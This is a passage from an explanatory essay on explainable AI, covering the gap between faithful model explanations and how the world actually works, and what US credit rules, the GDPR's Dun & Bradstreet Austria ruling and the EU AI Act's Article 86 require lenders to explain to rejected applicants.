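The study also doesn't show how much the maps contributed. Researchers already suspected fat cells, which is why one of the stains marked them. To test whether the maps are good guides, researchers would have to measure regions the maps did not highlight and see whether fewer of those were associated with diabetes.

Surprisingly, the most accurate networks used stains for nerve fibres and two kinds of hormone-producing cell, but not the stain for beta cells, the insulin-producing cells that most theories of the disease focus on. Oh takes this as a challenge to those theories. Klein and colleagues are more careful, noting that the nerve stain also faintly marks beta cells, so the networks may have had indirect information about them.

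### From a model to the world

Scientists who explain a network usually want to learn about the thing it predicts. Their evidence is that the network is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and that the explanation is faithful to it. In a paper published in June 2026, Oh and Helen Jin argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not show that the world works as the explanation describes.

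Their reason is that neither check covers how the phenomenon works. Reliability depends on outcomes, and faithfulness depends only on whether the explanation matches the network. Two networks could predict a disease perfectly, one by steps that resemble the biology and the other by different steps. Both would be reliable and could have faithful explanations, but only the first network's explanation would describe the disease. A scientist with just one of these networks couldn't tell which kind it was.

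A real neural network adds numbers the way hours add on a clock. It gets the sums right, and researchers have a nearly complete and faithful account of how it does so using cosines. That account doesn't show that people use cosines to add hours on a clock.

Scientists could try to avoid the problem by building known causes into the network from the start. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would then describe something real, but the scientists would have put that knowledge in themselves. The network could still work in its own way below the level of detail the scientists specified.

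In Oh and Jin's view, an explanation can still give scientists a hypothesis about how something might work, which other evidence then has to support. By that standard, the pancreas study gives researchers a reason to investigate whether fat cells harm islets, but experiments on the cells themselves would have to show that they do.

The argument also applies to transparent models, which weakens it as an objection to proxies. "Asthma lowers risk" accurately described a readable rule and matched the hospital records, but it was false as a claim about what asthma does to people. Astronomers once predicted the planets' movements quite accurately with an Earth-centred model that they fully understood. Durán uses this example to show that accuracy doesn't establish truth, while Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, uses it to show that a wrong model can be useful.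 Both are right, and which point matters depends on whether someone wants to predict where a planet will be or to know why it moves.

### What American lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the rejection, or to tell them how to get those reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failing score.

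The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor affected the decision, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two ways of picking the reasons. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. These can give different answers:

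| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant's points | 20 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 22 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 30 | 25 |

Compared with all applicants, this applicant is 15 points short on income and 12 on credit history, so income ranks first. Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is 10 points short on income and 15 on credit history, so credit history ranks first. For a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are Shapley values with the signs reversed, and the two methods correspond to two choices of background data. The law therefore allows some of the ambiguity that critics find in SHAP.

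Unfaithful explanations are less acceptable in credit decisions. Suppose a lender's network ignores length of residence, but people with short residences also tend to have short credit histories. SHAP values based on conditional averages could attribute part of the network's decision to residence, and a notice to a rejected applicant that listed it as a reason would be false. Marginal averages avoid this particular error. A global surrogate is riskier because it may disagree with the network about that applicant. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, and that this may not be possible for less interpretable models.

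A counterfactual explanation fits the American rule less well. "You would have got the loan with $10,000 more in your account" may be true even if the main reason for the refusal was a recent bankruptcy.

### What European law requires

European law has moved closer to counterfactuals. Lawyers disputed whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the right to explanation that Adadi and Berrada found in it, because the phrase appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. Mostowy (2020), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, argued that the right follows from Article 22, which lets people contest certain automated decisions. Mostowy describes an Uber driver who lost his job after the company's software flagged him. Uber told him only that he had engaged in "fraudulent activities", which gave him almost nothing to argue against. Mostowy concluded that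 counterfactuals, and explanations that let people experiment with the inputs, would best serve the purpose of Article 22.

The EU Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. The Court relied mainly on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides'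 interests.

This ruling directly supports step 3, because it gives the customer a right to something simpler than the model. A bank that sent a customer all 20,301 parameters of a small network would still break the rule, even though it had withheld nothing.

The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender can find this out by running the network on altered data, so it doesn't need a surrogate. If a program uses a surrogate to search for a suitable change, the lender should confirm the result on the real network before sending it. The answer is then true of that applicant on that day, though it may no longer hold after the applicant has spent two years saving. A LIME explanation or a list of Shapley values is less likely to meet the Court's standard. Neither directly shows what would have changed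 the result, and an account that merely resembles the procedure is unlikely to satisfy the words "actually applied".

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and that seriously affect someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when a human takes part in the decision and the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions don't apply.

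Under the Act's general timetable, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But as of December 2026, the EU has moved to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027. The postponed chapter includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification. Until then, a company can argue that the right is in force but that no system yet falls under it.

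A lender could sometimes comply with Article 86 without a proxy. If a loan officer weighs a network's risk score against the applicant's savings and job, the officer can explain how the score affected the decision and give the other reasons. But if the officer decides solely by whether the score passes a cutoff, the main elements of the decision are inside the network, and the officer can't explain them without some account of what the network did.
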